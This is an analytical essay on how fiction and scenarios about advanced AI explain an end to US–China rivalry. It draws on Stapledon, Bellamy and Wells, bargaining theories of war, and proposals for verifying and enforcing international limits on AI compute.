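# How imagined post-AGI futures settle the rivalry between the United States and China

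## The pattern, its history and the works that show it

In Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930), America and China become the last two great powers and go to war. The next chapter, *An Americanized Planet*, begins with both countries under one world government, and the narrator sees "no need to recount in detail" how they got there. Many recent descriptions of a future with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) treat the rivalry between the United States and China similarly. It has ended or stopped mattering by the time the main subject comes up, with little explanation of how that happened.

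An *unexplained settlement* is an end to great-power rivalry that an author asserts without showing how the rivals reached it, why they accepted it or what enforces it. The amount left unexplained varies. Stapledon's narrator does give a cause, but covers the whole episode in one paragraph. International big business passively resisted the two military governments until both gave way. This happened almost at once in China, with almost no bloodshed, while America went through a few weeks of martial law and some shootings.

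Missing steps of this kind matter because a description of the schools and hospitals of 2045 is only as credible as its assumption that two nuclear-armed rivals have stopped competing.

A few terms recur in this literature. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people can, and a post-AGI future is one in which AGI exists. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A *scenario* is a dated, step-by-step story of how the future could go. *Worldbuilding* means designing an imagined world in consistent detail, including its history, institutions and daily life.

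*Compute* means the chips and datacentres on which developers train and run AI. Developers measure how much of it a system needs by counting arithmetic operations. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) puts the training of OpenAI's model GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Compute matters to diplomacy because a treaty can set a measurable limit on it. In one story in *AI risk and policy forecasts from Metaculus and FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*, the United States leads the world, despite China's initial resistance, towards a treaty against training runs above roughly 10²⁸ operations, about five hundred times the GPT-4 figure.

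### Four questions

A reader can put the same four questions to any imagined peace between great powers.

1. Why did each side agree? Each needs its own reason, since terms that suit Washington may leave Beijing worse off than before.
2. How do they detect cheating? Verification is the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement.
3. What happens to a cheater? Enforcement covers both the penalty and the question of who is able to impose it.
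4. Whom did they ask? The people who live under a settlement include the citizens of the two powers and everyone else in the world.

### Four kinds of work

How full the answers need to be depends on what the author claims for the work.

A forecaster claims that something like the story is likely, so they have to explain what causes a peace just as they would a war or a market crash. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that they wrote their scenario by repeatedly asking "what would happen next", with no particular ending in view. They then wrote a second branch because they wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. That branch has a weaker claim to be a forecast, since they knew roughly where they wanted it to go.

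The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, calls its later scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* "a recommendation, not a prediction". An author who recommends a course of action has to show that governments could take it and that the result would hold, but not that they will take it. If the plan leaves out a step, nobody will know how to carry that step out.

Entrants to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* had to describe a plausible and consistent world, and the organisers told them that worldbuilding "is not prediction". The organisers also set the starting conditions, which included a balance of power among the United States, the European Union and China. Entrants who accepted these conditions were following the rules, so if the conditions need defending, the organisers are responsible for doing so.

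Novelists have the least obligation to justify the futures they imagine. In his preface to *Last and First Men*, Stapledon calls the book a work of fiction and aims at a future that is "possible, or at least not wholly impossible", a standard that allows a novelist to end a war in a paragraph.

These kinds overlap, and an author's label does not always show which kind a work belongs to. Edward Bellamy called *Looking Backward* (1888) a fanciful romance in form, but added in a postscript that he intended it "in all seriousness, as a forecast". The Future of Life Institute says that its contestants' worlds are not predictions, but it hopes they will inspire real initiatives.

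Other authors claim even less. The Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents two scenarios for 2035 for readers to criticise and stress-test, "not predictions or endorsements". AI World summarises five pathways, including "Diplomacy", in which worries about safety prompt international cooperation. The summary lists fragile enforcement among that path's drawbacks. The four questions still apply when a scenario is not offered as a prediction, because a reader cannot stress-test a peace without knowing what sustains it.

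### Bellamy's federation of nations

The device is much older than AI. Bellamy's narrator, Julian West, falls asleep in nineteenth-century Boston and wakes in the year 2000, in an America that has organised all its industry as a single national enterprise. His host, Dr Leete, explains the new order in many conversations, mostly about work, income and welfare. Foreign affairs come up at breakfast, when West says "by the way" that he has not yet asked about Europe.

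Leete replies briefly that the great nations of Europe, together with Australia, Mexico and parts of South America, have adopted the American system, and that a loose worldwide federation keeps the peace among them. An international council regulates their trade and "their joint policy toward the more backward races", whom the members are gradually educating up to what Leete calls civilised institutions. Each member runs its own internal affairs.

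Bellamy also explains how the nations trade. Each nation has a bureau that orders goods from the bureaus of other nations, and no nation may charge foreigners more than it charges its own citizens. The council clears the accounts at the end of each year. Debtor nations pay any remaining balance in staple goods, and the council can demand payment early if a balance grows large enough to cause ill feeling. The rules also cover emigrants, so if a man of twenty-one moves from England to America, America pays England an allowance for the cost of raising him.

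West also asks what would happen if a nation with a monopoly of some natural product refused to sell it. Leete answers that this has never happened. The law requires every nation to treat all the others alike, so a nation that refused one customer would cut itself off from the whole earth. This threat of a total boycott should deter offenders, since they would lose more than they gained. It suits a commercial offence by a country that depends on trade, but Leete does not consider an offender that could feed and arm itself. When West asks about overcharging, Leete first replies that the pricing rules make it impossible and then falls back on a general conviction "of the folly of selfishness".

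The end of war gets much less attention than the bookkeeping. Leete mentions only in passing, in an earlier conversation about disabled workers, that "fighting is gone by". He implies that it ended because America changed first and the other advanced nations imitated it. Bellamy gives the theory behind this in his postscript, which says that his forecast accords with "the principles of evolution". If all societies pass through the same stages, rivals only need to wait for each other to change and do not have to strike a bargain.

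The council has a policy towards the peoples whom Leete calls backward, but he mentions no seat for them on it. His list of reorganised nations includes no country in Asia or Africa. In *Equality* (1897), his second book about the year 2000, Bellamy wrote that what he had left out of the first had come to seem more important than what it contained, but he meant the book in general and did not single out the federation.

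### Wells's council of rulers

H. G. Wells gave the end of rivalry a much more violent cause. *The World Set Free* (1914), which he wrote in 1913, imagines a world war in the 1950s in which states drop atomic bombs that go on exploding for years. China and Japan destroy Moscow, the United States attacks Japan, and bombs eventually burn in more than two hundred cities and military centres.

In the chapter *The Ending of War*, Leblanc, the French ambassador in Washington, persuades the leaders of the surviving governments to meet in the mountains above Brissago, on Lake Maggiore. Ninety-three people come, including nine monarchs, the presidents of four republics, journalists and scientists. They renounce their separate powers and proclaim a world state on the first day. They next aim to take control of all the Carolinum, the fictional substance in the bombs, and all the plants that make it.

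Wells's narrator gives two explanations for their agreement. One is shock, since few people, as he puts it, stop to haggle in a fire escape. The other is fear. He claims that most of the energy behind armaments came from dread of armed neighbours and very little from appetite for conquest, so Europe was eager to drop its weapons once they began to go off in its own hands. This is a serious argument for why rulers would like to disarm together, but it doesn't explain why any of them would risk going first. Wells avoids this difficulty by his choice of characters. None of the ninety-three cares enough about power to accept catastrophe in order to keep it, and King Egbert, who presides, makes clear to his secretary that the talking is already done. He adds that China and the United States "will certainly fall in and obey", because their official rulers are at the meeting.

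One long episode is about cheating. Ferdinand Charles, the King of the Balkans, pretends to submit but keeps a store of bombs hidden at a farm. Leblanc announces that the council will disband the aircraft guarding it, then secretly doubles them. When an aeroplane approaches with three bombs on board, the guards force it down and kill the crew, but find nothing to show who sent it. Egbert then calls on the king, arranges a search of the capital for two days later and has him ground every Balkan aircraft in the meantime. The delay works as a trap, because the king tries to move the bombs by night. Patrols with searchlights track him to a barn and shoot him there, along with a servant who is holding up his hands in surrender. Egbert remarks that this is "about the best thing that could have happened".

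The episode raises a problem that any disarmament agreement faces, because a small hidden stock of weapons becomes more valuable as other states disarm. Ferdinand Charles plans to destroy the council and then send his aircraft out over a defenceless world. Wells's answer is surveillance, deception and overwhelming force, which succeed against one small kingdom. Japanese rebels who seize an arsenal near Osaka also fail, because their own countrymen turn on them.

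Wells says far less about everyone else's weapons. Early in the chapter, the narrator says that adventurers and "irreconcilables" everywhere have the simple apparatus for making new bombs. By the next chapter, *The New Phase*, the council has secured the existing supplies. The narrator mentions this in a subordinate clause before turning to demobilisation and food.

Egbert's secretary, a former professor of world politics, asks about consent before the meeting opens. The king replies that the governed "will show their consent by silence". Once in power, the council puts off writing a constitution indefinitely. Hungry and homeless people obey it because it feeds them, and the narrator calls rations "the best of all credentials". He also admits that the government was "of an extravagant illegality". He says its critics, who were especially numerous in India, had some reason to complain that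 it overrode national customs and ignored religious rules.

The council responds by giving every adult on earth a vote, on terms that change very little:

- The world votes in ten enormous constituencies.
- Members sit for life unless voters recall them, and at the first election voters recall nobody.
- The election adds fifty members, of whom the council itself had recommended twenty-seven.

Two new members who want home rule for India ask how to bring in a Bill and learn that the council has no such procedure. The narrator tells this as a joke at their expense.

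So *The World Set Free* contains some answer to all four questions, but its answer to why the rulers agreed is the weakest. Wells conceded as much in a preface he wrote after the First World War. He wrote that he had supposed "a sort of epidemic of sanity" among rulers, whereas the real war had produced a feeble League of Nations without the United States, Russia or most of the colonised peoples. He suggested that the disaster had been too small or too slow to cause the moral shock his plot required. That explanation lets him keep the theory but makes it very hard to test, since any failure to unite can be taken as proof that the catastrophe was not big enough.

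Like Bellamy, Wells presents union as something history was heading towards anyway. His narrator says that even without the bombs, responsible people would eventually have met and planned a common future, only more slowly. An author who believes this has less reason to describe a bargain.

### From two rival blocs to the works about AI

Stapledon's novel comes closest to this report's subject, because its rivals are America and China. He explains their quarrel in far more detail than the changeover that ends it. In the chapter *America and China*, the League of Nations splits over Japan into two leagues, one under each power. New techniques then make it profitable to extract fuel in Antarctica, which lies outside the authority of the international board that controls the world's fuel. America gets there first. China fears that America will use the fuel to remake the world in its own image,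 and demands that the board take charge. A dispute about child labour in Indian factories and a raid on an American bank in China then set off the war.

A treaty would therefore have had to settle, first of all, who controls the Antarctic fuel, but the paragraph on the changeover in *An Americanized Planet* does not mention the fuel. A dozen millionaires hold power in the new state, under an American President and a Chinese Vice-President. China spends the first months of world unity fighting a plague of insanity that America had spread there during the war, and then Americanises faster.

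Works about AI keep the rivals and change the means of settling the rivalry. Four devices recur:

- Peace by rule: the organisers of an exercise make great-power peace a starting condition, and the participants build on it.
- Victory: one side gains such a lead in AI that the other can no longer resist it.
- A treaty made by machines: AI systems work out the agreement between the two powers, as in *AI 2027*.
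- A negotiated deal: the governments themselves agree to limit AI, as in *AI 2040*, where American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

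## Why rivals fail to agree and what holds an agreement together

Governments regularly fight wars and build weapons when an agreement would have left all of them better off. The United States and China could therefore fail to reach a deal even though a war would be ruinous for both. Political scientists have worked out several reasons why this happens, and an author who imagines a peace between the two countries has to deal with each of them.

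### Why a bargain should exist

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that war destroys things. Two sides that fight could have agreed beforehand on the division they end up with, and kept what the war destroyed. An explanation of war therefore has to show why they couldn't reach a settlement both preferred, not just that a government expected to gain from fighting.

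His example is two people dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

The same reasoning works for states. Suppose A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would inflict losses of *a* on A and *b* on B whoever wins, measured as shares of whatever they are fighting over. Both then prefer any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* to war. The range is as wide as the two losses added together, so the more destructive the war would be, the more room there is for agreement.

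Fearon treats each state as a single rational decision-maker. He accepts that some leaders cause wars because they are irrational or because they benefit while their citizens suffer, but he asks why wars would still happen without such leaders.

### Hidden strength and prizes that nobody can share

One reason rivals fail to agree is that governments know things about their own forces that their rivals don't, and they have a motive to bluff. If each of the two people in the example feels certain of winning, each expects to gain $80 by fighting, so no split of the $100 can satisfy both.

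Rivals who disagree about which of them would win a war can't easily settle the question by talking, because neither has reason to believe the other's boasts, and real proof can give away a plan. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders believed they could almost certainly beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but it couldn't convince the Russians of this without showing them how it meant to win, which would have made winning less likely. A government with a secret AI system would be in a similar position if demonstrating the system helped its rival copy or counter it.

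In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that hidden information is a poor explanation for some wars. In the standard models, two states that knew everything about each other would never fight. But Britain became less willing to satisfy Hitler as it grew more certain of his aims during 1939.

Some prizes also seem impossible to divide, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. Fearon thinks that this rarely causes wars by itself, because states can usually add money or other concessions to even out a deal. They can even draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. Superintelligence might look like an indivisible prize if whoever built it first controlled everything afterwards. Powell shows that even then the rivals would do better to hold a lottery with the same odds as the war, because they would avoid the damage of fighting. But nothing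 would force the loser to accept the result.

### A rival who is getting stronger

The lottery fails because of a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain fails, even though both sides would prefer it, because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. The problem is worst when the balance of power is about to change.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize that yields 100 a year for three years. A war would inflict a one-time loss of 10 on each of them, and the winner would take the full yield for all the remaining years. B has a 50% chance of winning if it fights now. But A is growing stronger, so B's chance will fall to 20% after the first year.

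If A and B shared the prize equally for three years, each would get 150. If B fought at the start, each could expect 0.5 × 300 − 10 = 140, so both would prefer to share.

But B has no reason to expect the sharing to last. After the first year, fighting for the remaining 200 is worth only 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30 to B, so A can cut B's total share of the last two years to 30 and B would gain nothing by fighting. B can therefore expect at most 100 + 30 = 130 from peace. That is less than the 140 it expects from fighting at the start, so B fights even if A offers it everything in the first year.

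A doesn't want this war either, since it would get 170 from peace and only 140 from fighting. It would gladly promise B a bit more in later years, but B knows that A could break this promise once it was strong enough.

B attacks because, as Fearon puts it, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept after its rival has grown stronger. B acts without hatred or misunderstanding, and without expecting A to attack it later. Fearon finds the same fear in Germany in 1914. Russia could have promised to leave Austria-Hungary's interests in the Balkans alone, but everyone knew it would push harder there once it was stronger.

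Several assumptions carry the result, and changing them can bring peace:

- B's chance of winning falls a long way. If it fell only to 30%, the last two years would be worth 50 to B, and peace at up to 150 would beat war. B fights only if its chance drops below 25%.
- The fall is fast. If B's chance dropped to 35% after year one and to 20% after year two, its position at the start of year two would be worth 60. A could then keep the peace by giving B a little over 80 in the first year.
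- The war is cheap compared with the prize. If it cost each side more than 50, B would do better to take its 100 in year one and accept whatever came next.
- Victory is final. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the theory doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. If A could lose the war and then rebuild, B would face the same decline again.

The example also assumes that A keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting later. A would expect to get 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 from a later war, so it could leave B up to 50 of the remaining 200 and do no worse than by fighting. If B could count on that 50, peace would be worth up to 150 to B, and B would have no reason to attack.

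Powell's general rule allows for this more generous possibility. Bargaining must break down when the amount the rising state could win by force grows, from one period to the next, by more than the total that peace would save. If the prize lasts three years, what A can expect from fighting rises from 140 to 150. This gain of 10 is less than the 20 that peace saves, so the war is avoidable. If the prize lasted four years, A's expected gain from fighting would rise from 190 to 230. B would then expect 190 from an immediate war and at most 170 from peace, so it would fight even if A were as generous as it could credibly be.

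### How well an AI race fits the example

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this theory to AI and argues that hidden information and, above all, commitment problems create a significant risk of war shortly before one state develops superintelligence.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Their paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes how AI that automates AI research might produce far more capable systems within months or a couple of years. That speed is dangerous because a country that was only slightly behind could become helpless in that time. Even if the leading country sincerely offered to share the benefits, its rival would still have to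 ask what would make the leader keep sharing them after it had won.

The example also requires the weaker side to see the change coming, and this part fits less well. Scher and colleagues judge that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to halt AI development. A government that doesn't expect superintelligence has no reason to start a war over it and little reason to sign a treaty about it.

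An attack might also gain only a delay, because bombs can destroy datacentres but the knowledge of how to build AI would survive.

Nuclear weapons make the biggest difference. They make a full-scale war far more destructive than anything in the example, and they protect a country that has fallen behind in everything else. The theory therefore predicts a major war over AI only if leaders believe that AI could neutralise a nuclear arsenal, or that they can attack without setting off a nuclear exchange. Because sabotage is much less destructive than war, some strategists propose threatening it to deter a race.

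The leading country could also give away part of its advantage. Fearon notes that a rising state can have good reason to do this, and that the European powers used to expect a state that gained territory to let its rivals gain some too. A country leading in AI could offer its rival chips or access to its models.

The drawback of handing over chips is that they are a source of power, so the recipient enters the next negotiation stronger. In 1939 Stalin demanded that Finland give up some tiny islands that he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. In Fearon's view, both governments clearly wished to avoid the war that followed.

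### Inspections that reveal too much

If power shifts slowly enough, the two sides can make a deal, but each must be able to tell whether the other is keeping it. In principle, a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so seldom do this, even though the world spent about 2.2% of its output on armed forces in 2016.

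In their model, B can arm in secret, and A can respond with an attack or with an arms race. Alternatively, the two can make a deal in which A gives B better terms in return for not arming. Inspections under this deal have to meet two requirements:

- Transparency: A must be likely enough to catch B cheating that B would rather comply and keep the better terms.
- Security: A must not learn so much about B's weaknesses that it would rather attack than keep the deal.

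Suppose that B will cheat unless inspectors have at least a 60% chance of catching it, but that inspections thorough enough to give even a 40% chance would tempt A to attack. No level of inspection would then deter B from cheating without tempting A to attack, so there is no deal, although both sides want one. The model also implies that if inspections revealed nothing useful to an attacker, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

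Iraq is the clearest of their historical cases. Its government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use their findings to overthrow it. American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence that the programmes were continuing, but presumed they were because Iraq had successfully hidden such work before. The United States invaded in 2003.

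Coe and Vaynman find the same difficulty between the two world wars. France would not accept comprehensive arms limits without inspections, while Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its forces were. The great powers did limit the building of large warships, which their spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside the other's territory.

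This explanation covers arms races that account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Other scholars instead blame domestic politics or the American desire for nuclear superiority. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents of arms control are hard to win over because neither side will allow inspections strict enough to reassure the other's hawks.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what else inspectors can see while looking for violations. A ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs is fairly easy to monitor, because the plants are few, large and slow. A ban on turning this material into bombs would need inspections at many military bases.

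AI has something in common with both. The largest datacentres are few and conspicuous, so inspectors can find them. But from the outside, a datacentre training a dangerous model may look the same as one running an ordinary commercial service. Datacentres also hold things their owners badly want to protect, including customers' data and model weights, the numbers a spy could copy to steal a whole system.

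AI's many civilian uses also make agreement harder, because states want to restrict military uses without giving up valuable civilian ones. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies this problem across many technologies.

### Checking who has the chips and what they run

Most plans for an AI treaty limit compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this as a substitute for an ideal treaty, which might allow a powerful model only after an international body had approved a detailed argument that it was safe. Researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to judge such arguments, so the report uses a limit on training compute instead.

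Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say inspectors have to check both that the AI work a country declares follows the rules and that the country isn't doing undeclared work elsewhere. Their study covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

The search for undeclared work starts with a register of chips. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so a treaty authority could record each new one as it left the factory and follow it to its owner. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues would look for them through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence agencies and surprise inspections. They don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, since each side would suspect the other of hiding chips.

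Inspectors who know where the chips are must then find out what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe three technical methods:

1. Security features inside a chip could record its activity. This gives the most detailed view, but a country has to trust whoever supplied the chip.
2. Devices on the network cables could intercept the data that chips send to each other, and inspectors could compare it with what the owner claims to be running.
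3. Sensors could measure something physical, such as electricity use. Inspectors would estimate from this how much computing had taken place and see whether the declared work accounted for all of it.

Three more proposed methods rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage. Each of the six methods could provide evidence independently, so anyone cheating would have to evade several at once.

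Researchers designed some of these devices to address the spying problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for instance, proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that captures a cluster's network traffic and processes it in a way both sides could trust. If it worked, it would allow stricter inspections without revealing more information.

The most useful methods are also the least ready. The table gives assessments that researchers published between July 2025 and September 2026.

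| Method | What it could show | How ready it is | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a building | Established, but invasive | *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) |
| Video inspection | The same, from a distance | Fairly established; invasive mainly while inspectors set it up | *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whether staff know of a secret project | Needs little preparation, but nobody knows how well it would work | Baker and colleagues |
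| Location checks based on signal delays | Roughly where a chip is | Software versions are close to usable; versions built into hardware need research | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) |
| Network monitoring devices | Whether a cluster ran only the work its owner declared | A schematic design | *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* |
| Meters inside chips | How much computing a chip has done | In research and development | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
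| Proof of training | Whether a training run happened as its owner described | In research and development | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |

A treaty signed in 2026 would therefore have to depend on in-person inspections of datacentres and on informants, the methods a suspicious government is least likely to accept. An author who sets a treaty in the 2030s can reasonably assume better devices, but someone has to fund and test them first, and Baker and colleagues expect the technical methods to be open to evasion until then. Checks on exported chips could give governments some practice. The United States already restricts these exports, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that methods proven there could later support a treaty.

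### Punishing a cheat without a world police

Inspectors can only report violations, so even perfect monitoring is of little use if nobody acts on what it finds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an AI agreement into its rules, the institutions that settle disputes and penalise violations, and the technical checks. The paper covers only the checks and leaves out legal and political obstacles. Much of the research on AI treaties also focuses on technical checks.

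No higher authority enforces agreements between states, so they must punish violations themselves. The simplest way is reciprocity, in which one side stops complying if the other does. This works for trade or the exchange of data, where cheating brings only a small gain and the two sides will deal with each other again. It fails when a single betrayal can destroy the victim. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both like to live in peace, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The one who is killed cannot retaliate. If a secret AI project could give one country a permanent advantage, the other country's threat to restart its own project afterwards would not deter cheating.

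Sanctions penalize cheating without violence, but they take time, need the cooperation of many countries, and are much harder to use against the United States or China than against a small economy.

States can also give each other hostages. Rulers once guaranteed treaties by handing over relatives, who would be in danger if the ruler broke his word. The 1972 treaty against missile defences worked on the same principle by leaving American and Soviet cities exposed to retaliation. *AI 2040* applies the idea to datacentres and calls it mutually assured compute destruction. Hostages avoid the weakness of reciprocity, as long as the side that was cheated can still carry out its threat.

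The last resort for enforcing an agreement is force, which can also be used against a state that isn't cheating, as it was against Iraq. An author can instead invent an enforcer that doesn't exist in the real world. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, does this with Consensus-1, an AI that the two sides design together.

### How arms agreements end

Imagined treaties tend to last, but real ones often end because a government withdraws or the treaty expires. Both have happened to the START treaties on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. START I expired in December 2009, leaving more than a year without inspections before its successor, New START, came into force in 2011. START II never came into force, because Russia abandoned it in June 2002 in response to the United States leaving the treaty on missile defences the day before.

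New START allowed a single extension of up to five years. When the United States and Russia agreed to it in early 2021, *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman 2021) described a collective sigh of relief. In 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's exchange of information because of the war, which was unrelated to the treaty. The extension ran out in February 2026. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three other agreements that had already collapsed, on intermediate-range missiles, surveillance flights and conventional forces in Europe.

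The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 shows that an agreement can fail even when the inspected side complies. Iran accepted close inspections and limits on enriching uranium in return for relief from sanctions. The United States pulled out in May 2018, after a change of president, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the limits. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. The commitment problem therefore also applies to the party that offers the rewards, and an elected government finds it particularly hard to bind its successor.

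These agreements had real effects while they lasted. But a scenario in which peace holds from 2030 to 2045 requires fifteen years of stability from two governments that will change leaders and quarrel about other things.

### What a treaty on superintelligence has to contain

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published an unusually complete plan for an agreement that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while leaving existing AI systems in use. Their proposal includes a draft text and covers many separate decisions that an author skips by writing only that the powers "signed a treaty".

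A treaty first needs a limit that inspectors can apply. The proposal gives example figures, which divide training runs into three groups:

| Total operations in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Free to go ahead |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The plan's limit on computing is very strict. GPT-4 took about twenty times as much as the plan would allow for any new model, according to the estimate in *AI 2027*.

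A fixed limit on computing also weakens with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, what once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²² after three years. They conclude that a treaty must restrict some AI research as well as chips, which they admit is controversial. Inspectors would check compliance with the research limits through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible partly because they believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

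The next clauses would require anyone with more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, sixteen would reach the lower threshold in about two weeks but take about four years to reach the banned level. The rule therefore catches serious projects long before they become dangerous, unless somebody links many small collections together. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until tamper-resistant devices could replace some of their visits.

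The plan gives decision-making power to an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China, and can expand later. Scher and colleagues argue that this small membership reflects who has power and makes the agreement easier to change. Other countries would be bound by the restrictions without a guaranteed seat.

A council of two also cannot settle its members' accusations against each other by majority vote, so a treaty needs a procedure for disputes. Under the Iran deal, a complaint went through a series of committees with short deadlines. If they failed to resolve it, United Nations sanctions returned automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the sanctions came back. It would be hard to copy in a treaty between the United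 States and China, because neither depends on the other's permission to trade with the world the way Iran depended on the permission of other powers.

The treaty's response to violations starts with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and can escalate to whatever steps are necessary to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the development of superintelligence. These measures are easiest to imagine against a smaller country. If the United States or China violated the treaty, only the other could stop it, and it would have to threaten the kind of conflict the treaty was supposed to prevent.

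Withdrawal terms are just as difficult to set. New START let either party leave with three months' notice. That is tolerable when a country needs years to build missiles and submarines, but Scher and colleagues accept that a country which kept its chips might restart AI development quickly, leaving others little time to respond. A workable clause would need a longer notice period, or a rule that the chips stayed under guard after a member left. Destroying the chips instead might give the world a decade or more of warning, but everyone would lose the benefits of the AI systems that run on them.

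The treaty must also specify when it ends. Suggested conditions for ending it include strong controls on misuse and a research field that has succeeded for years at making AI systems do what people intend. The two governments could easily disagree about whether they had met these conditions, particularly if one of them expected to win the race that followed.

The hardest part of imagining an agreement is explaining why anyone would sign it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that the technical details matter only once both sides are open to a deal in principle. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. They propose starting with small confidence-building steps, and they believe that leaders would act if they understood the danger of extinction. Wells's rulers had a similar change of heart only after an atomic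 war.

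## Peace written into the rules of the exercise

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies, held a worldbuilding contest in 2022. It told entrants to assume that the great powers would still be at peace in 2045, at least five years after AGI arrived. Entrants had to invent the history leading to that outcome.

### The contest and its rules

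The contest opened on 1 January 2022 and closed on 15 April. According to the Future of Life Institute, 144 teams took part, with 352 members from 44 countries. The judges picked 20 finalists, and the public could comment on them for a month before the judges ranked them.

The institute advertised up to $100,000 in prizes. First prize was $20,000, followed by two prizes of $10,000, five of $2,000 and ten of $1,000, and the judges could award up to five extra prizes for anything they particularly liked. Larger teams got more, so a team of five would have received $40,000 for first place.

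Each entry had four parts:

- a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one statistic for every year
- two short stories, each about a day in somebody's life in 2045
- answers to a set of questions, most of them limited to 250 words
- an original piece of art, music or video.

Entrants also had to accept seven ground rules. The year is 2045, and AGI has existed for at least five years. Technology is advancing rapidly, and AI is transforming the world sector by sector. The United States, the European Union and China have managed "a steady, if uneasy, power equilibrium", while India, Africa and South America are quickly becoming major players. The world has avoided major wars and other global catastrophes. It is not a dystopia, and its future looks bright.

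The organisers explained these choices in a podcast, *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (Future of Life Institute, 2022). Aguirre said they wanted AI to be the one big change, so they kept the rest of the world close to the present. There would still be three main centres of power in 2045, rather than a single world government or countless small states.

### What entrants had to explain

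The rules excluded worlds in which AGI led to war or to one country's dominance, so people who expected either outcome could not submit a world that matched their expectations.

But entrants could not ignore the rivalry. One of the fourteen questions in the Future of Life Institute's launch announcement was how each world had avoided "major AI/AGI arms races and wars". In a note added on 21 January, the institute said the rules were meant to make participants focus on how exactly the world might avoid wars and upsets in the balance of power. Aguirre likewise said in the podcast that resolving the tension between such a powerful technology and such a familiar world was part of the entrants' job.

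The form left entrants fewer than 250 words to explain the absence of an arms race. The longest answer, at 500 words, was about where national decision-making power lay in the United States, the European Union and China, and how AI had changed that. Entrants could answer this question fully without mentioning relations between the three powers, because it concerned politics inside each one.

Entrants also answered questions about how AGI had stayed under control, whether one AI system was much more powerful than the rest, and how countries had changed the way they governed new technology. They could mention inspections and penalties in any of these answers, but no question was about how one power would catch another cheating or what would happen next. No question covered whether people had agreed to the new arrangements, either. The closest were two about human rights, one on the United States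 and one on a country of the entrant's choice.

Entrants had to date their settlements in the timeline, whereas Stapledon gave no date for his. But they could still cover a treaty in a single line.

### A club of democracies

The futurist David Wood posted his submission, *Timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022), on his blog. In his timeline, deaths from violence fall from 590,000 in 2022 to 59 in 2045. His answers cover monitoring and punishment as well as the reasons for peace.

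In one scenario, peace comes after a series of conflicts. Iran and Israel fight a cyber war in 2024, Russia's president loses power amid turmoil in 2026, and North and South Korea exchange missiles in 2027. A destructive cyber battle over Taiwan follows in 2028. A new generation of leaders then decides that this must never happen again and agrees to decommission certain kinds of weapons.

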